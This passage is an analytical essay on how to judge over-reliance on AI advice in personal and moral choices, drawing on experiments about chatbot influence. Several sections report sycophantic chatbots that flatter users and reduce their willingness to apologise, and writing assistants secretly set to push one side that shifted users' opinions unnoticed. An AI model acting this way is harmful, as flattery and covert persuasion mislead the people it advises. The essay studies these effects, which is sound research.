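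A single request often mixes all three. Maya's decision depends on Tom's gambling as well as on what she wants, and an essay about social media contains claims about teenagers' health that are true or false. Philosophers disagree about whether moral dilemmas have true answers. Even if such answers exist, researchers have no agreed list of them to score against.

The usual standards still work for part of Maya's question. Researchers could judge her strategy for relying on a forecast about Tom if they knew how often a model's forecasts about such promises came true. They need a different standard for the rest of her question.

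### Reaching a goal and feeling better later

Without a correct answer, researchers can judge reliance by whether people got what they wanted, as Ibrahim and colleagues do in their outcome-based definition. Its main attraction is that people decide for themselves what the advice is for. If a columnist wants an essay that an editor will accept, and the editor accepts it, a researcher has little right to insist that the columnist relied too much on AI.

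But people can want the wrong thing from advice. Suppose Maya has read Tom's private messages and wants to stop feeling guilty. A chatbot tells her she did nothing wrong, and her guilt goes away. She has reached her goal, but Tom may still deserve an apology.

Many people seem to want this kind of reassurance. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three chatbots: a sycophantic one that affirmed whatever they thought, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

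Researchers can judge reliance on AI by people's later well-being, without taking their goals at face value or deciding who was right. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the advice. They were as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice, yet their well-being was no better or worse than the control group's.

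This is evidence of considerable influence, although it relies on people's own reports of what they did. It doesn't show that they followed the advice too readily. Three weeks is a short time to judge a career change, and the average could have stayed the same because some people benefited while others suffered.

Longer studies have found small harms or short-lived benefits. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The sycophantic chatbot's users spent no less time with other people. A month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), found that chatbots designed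 to seek a relationship with users briefly improved their mood but not their psychosocial health.

Well-being also fails as a general standard for judging reliance. A man might ask a chatbot whether to stay with his wife, who has dementia, decide to stay, and feel worse for years without regretting his decision. His unhappiness doesn't show that he relied too much on the chatbot.

### Endorsement on reflection

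Perhaps people rely appropriately when they would still endorse the result after thinking it over. This standard is most plausible when the question is about a person's own values, because nobody else can judge better. But the assistant may have instilled the view that the person endorses.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

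The assistant also shifted participants' opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the assistant's suggestions, so few participants had simply pasted in its text. Most did not notice the slant. Even among people whose own view the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

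Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed people to it. They can therefore show that the groups differed but not which individuals changed their minds. They also cannot show that anyone was influenced too much, since some writers may have met a good argument they had never considered. But the two assistants moved opinion in opposite directions, so if there is a best-informed view of social media, at least one group moved away from it.

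Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, with two experiments on 2,582 people, covering topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that attitudes moved about half a point towards the assistant's view on a five-point scale, and that even people who did not accept the suggested text shifted. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did, and telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the change.

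It is difficult to fix the standard by requiring that people still endorse a view after learning where it came from. Some participants learned from a warning that the assistant was biased and kept the view anyway. Either the view had become their own, or they could no longer tell what they would have thought without the assistant.

A writer can also judge every suggestion carefully and still end up with a slanted essay. In the *Reactive Writers* (2026) experiment, participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant determined which ideas they saw. For example, someone who agrees with three arguments for the death penalty and three against it may see only the three in favor, then write a one-sided essay and agree with every sentence in it.

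### Independence of judgement

Another standard is whether the judgement was really the person's own. This standard is most clearly appealing when the advice is arbitrary. If Maya would have stayed had the chatbot happened to produce the word "stay", her decision depended on something that had nothing to do with her or Tom.

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers before asking about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version of the dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path.

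Among participants who saw a ChatGPT answer favouring the sacrifice, 63% thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% of those who saw an answer opposing it. Yet across the experiment, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without advice. The analysis excluded most participants, keeping only the 767 who correctly recalled both the advice and its source.

In a second experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) removed the arguments from some of the answers. They also told some participants that the advice came from a human "moral advisor". The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants thought it right to push the stranger.

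| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

Arguments made no detectable difference here, although they did in experiments on factual questions. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas unpleasant and welcome any advice that gets them out of one.

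Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, the first row implies that at least 43% of the people in it would have answered differently if they had seen the opposite advice. This is strong evidence that people depended on the advice, but weaker evidence that they depended on it too much, because no group judged the dilemma without advice and the answer had no consequences. A person who finds the two options equally bad, with only five minutes and $1.25 at stake, may reasonably let anything decide between them. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, also found that advice had less influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

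People may be harder to influence when their own money is involved. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. People who first discussed it with ChatGPT pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to another participant and £30.40 with no advice. The differences were not statistically significant, but with about 140 people in each group, the results are compatible with ChatGPT having lowered pledges by as much as about £10 or raised them by up to about £1.

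The model had adapted its advice to the people receiving it. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it suggested an amount during a conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. An adviser whose suggestions end up close to the user's own view can leave donations unchanged and still make people more confident in what they already wanted to do.

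Independence fails as a standard here. Suppose Maya goes to the chatbot believing that an argument was entirely Tom's fault, and leaves believing it more firmly. She meets the standard because she already held that opinion, but she may have relied on the chatbot to avoid an uncomfortable thought.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this kind of reassurance in three experiments with 2,405 people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whom the chatbot affirmed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

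The experiment shows that the chatbot's attitude mattered, but not which group ended up with the better view. The researchers had only one side of each story, and some participants may have been in the right. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval, so part of the gap between the groups could come from disapproval making people too contrite. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did compare sycophantic and neutral chatbots, in a single conversation with each of 1,099 people, and found that sycophancy did not make them blame the other person more. That result doesn't settle whether sycophancy made people think better of themselves, which they can do without thinking worse of the other person.

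In their other two experiments, Cheng and colleagues substituted Reddit votes for a right answer, using dilemmas from a forum whose members had voted that the person asking was in the wrong. Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users tend to be argumentative, which makes an ordinary adviser look sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings on models' rates of affirmation also hold with other human judges. Maier and colleagues' own comparison partly supports those findings, since ChatGPT affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations and human advisers did so in 47%. But agreeing more often than people do is excessive only if people agree roughly as often as they should. In their 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng and colleagues said they were not defining ideal behaviour, which would vary with the individual, context and culture.

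### Diversity across users

The last substitute is to measure how similar different people's essays become, which researchers can do without knowing which essay is right. Each essay may be reasonable on its own, but if essays grow more alike, society has fewer ideas to argue from and may overlook the best one. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites work by Padmakumar and He, who found that the similarity of people's argumentative essays depended on which model they wrote with. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people who had written with a language model produced less diverse ideas, even after they stopped using it.

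However, opinions can remain diverse even when people depend completely on AI. Suppose everyone asks the inconsistent ChatGPT of 2022 about the bridge, half receive each answer, and all of them follow the advice they get. Opinion will be split evenly, which is as diverse as it can be on a yes-or-no question, but nobody will have thought about it. Individual users are also not to blame for similarity. A columnist cannot tell from a single draft that a thousand others have received the same argument, so loss of diversity is a better reason to criticise a product than a person.

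### The argument from autonomy

All five standards concern what reliance leads to or what a judgement depends on. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deference can be wrong in itself. They object to strong automation bias, and their first argument concerns a radiologist whose software labels a lung nodule benign.

1. People act autonomously only if they are not acting on beliefs that they could easily recognise as incompatible.
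2. The radiologist sees irregular edges, knows that the patient smokes, and concludes that the nodule needs investigating.
3. The radiologist discharges the patient anyway, believing that the software has more authority.
4. This action conflicts with the radiologist's own conclusion, so it is not autonomous.

The step from 3 to 4 is the weak one. A radiologist can consistently believe both "this looks suspicious to me" and "the software is usually right when we disagree", and may sensibly discharge the patient. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that the argument does not cover people who are unsure of their own assessment.

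They offer two other arguments. The first is that autonomy also requires the ability to revise one's beliefs, so if an operator sees a system make repeated mistakes and still trusts it as much as ever, that trust is probably not autonomous. The second is that autonomous people must regard themselves as entitled to decide. Workplaces can weaken this attitude by presenting software as objective, requiring anyone who departs from its advice to justify doing so, and letting skills decline. Deferring against the evidence may then be a sign that the operator no longer feels entitled to disagree.

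A separate argument concerns what the radiologist owes the patient.

1. When a decision may gravely affect someone, a human being has a duty to exercise moral judgement over it.
2. Exercising judgement means being able to justify the decision by reasons that bear on this case.
3. A person who defers can say only that the system has generally been reliable.
4. Deferring therefore fails the duty, even if a human formally made the decision.

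The third premise is too strong if it means that reliability never counts as a reason in a particular case, because the software's record with nodules like this one is relevant to this patient. The argument works better against someone who cannot explain why the opposing evidence should be outweighed.

### Private choices and a friend's advice

Jovchevski and colleagues limit the duty to high-stakes decisions, but they take autonomy to be about how to live one's own life, so the arguments about autonomy might also apply to Maya.

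The first objection is stronger in Maya's case. Suppose she has concluded that she wants to stay, but leaves because the chatbot told her to. The radiologist could reply that the software is better at assessing nodules, but it is much less plausible that a chatbot is better than Maya at judging what she wants. People do misjudge what will make them happy, so the same reply could work for Maya, but it would need evidence about her.

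The argument about revising beliefs is weaker here because Maya will rarely see a clear mistake. She never finds out how the other choice would have gone, so she does not accumulate evidence that should lower her trust. The argument about feeling entitled to decide applies only partly. No employer makes her justify ignoring a chatbot, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

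The duty to exercise judgement applies less clearly to her. Leaving will hurt Tom, and he could reasonably resent learning that she never weighed the decision herself. But he has no right to her company in the way that a patient has a right to competent care. An opinion essay rarely affects anyone so directly, and asking for help choosing a film raises no such duty.

Now suppose that a friend told Maya to leave, and she left only because the friend said so. Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of deference covers people as well as software, so if the chatbot compromised her autonomy, the friend did too. The experiments also give no reason to treat human advice as harmless. Krügel and colleagues' moral advisor was as influential as ChatGPT, and when Cheng and colleagues presented identical replies as coming from a person or an AI, the effect on people's judgements did not differ. Observers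 may be about as strict in both cases. According to Maier and colleagues, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that the source of advice affected how responsible people seemed for acting selfishly, but not how much others paid to punish them.

The friend may still deserve more trust. A friend who has known the couple for six years has seen how Tom behaves and remembers what Maya said about children before the argument, while the chatbot may have only the account Maya typed that evening. That advantage can disappear if the friend dislikes Tom or wants Maya as a flatmate. The chatbot's advice is also not necessarily worse in general. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted advice on Reddit.

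Maya can therefore over-rely on AI too, though in a narrower sense than the radiologist. She relied too much on the chatbot if she deferred to it on a point where it had no better evidence than she did, and failed to consider things she regards as important. An observer could establish this by asking her what she wants, what information the chatbot had and what she considered before packing, without deciding whether she should have left Tom.
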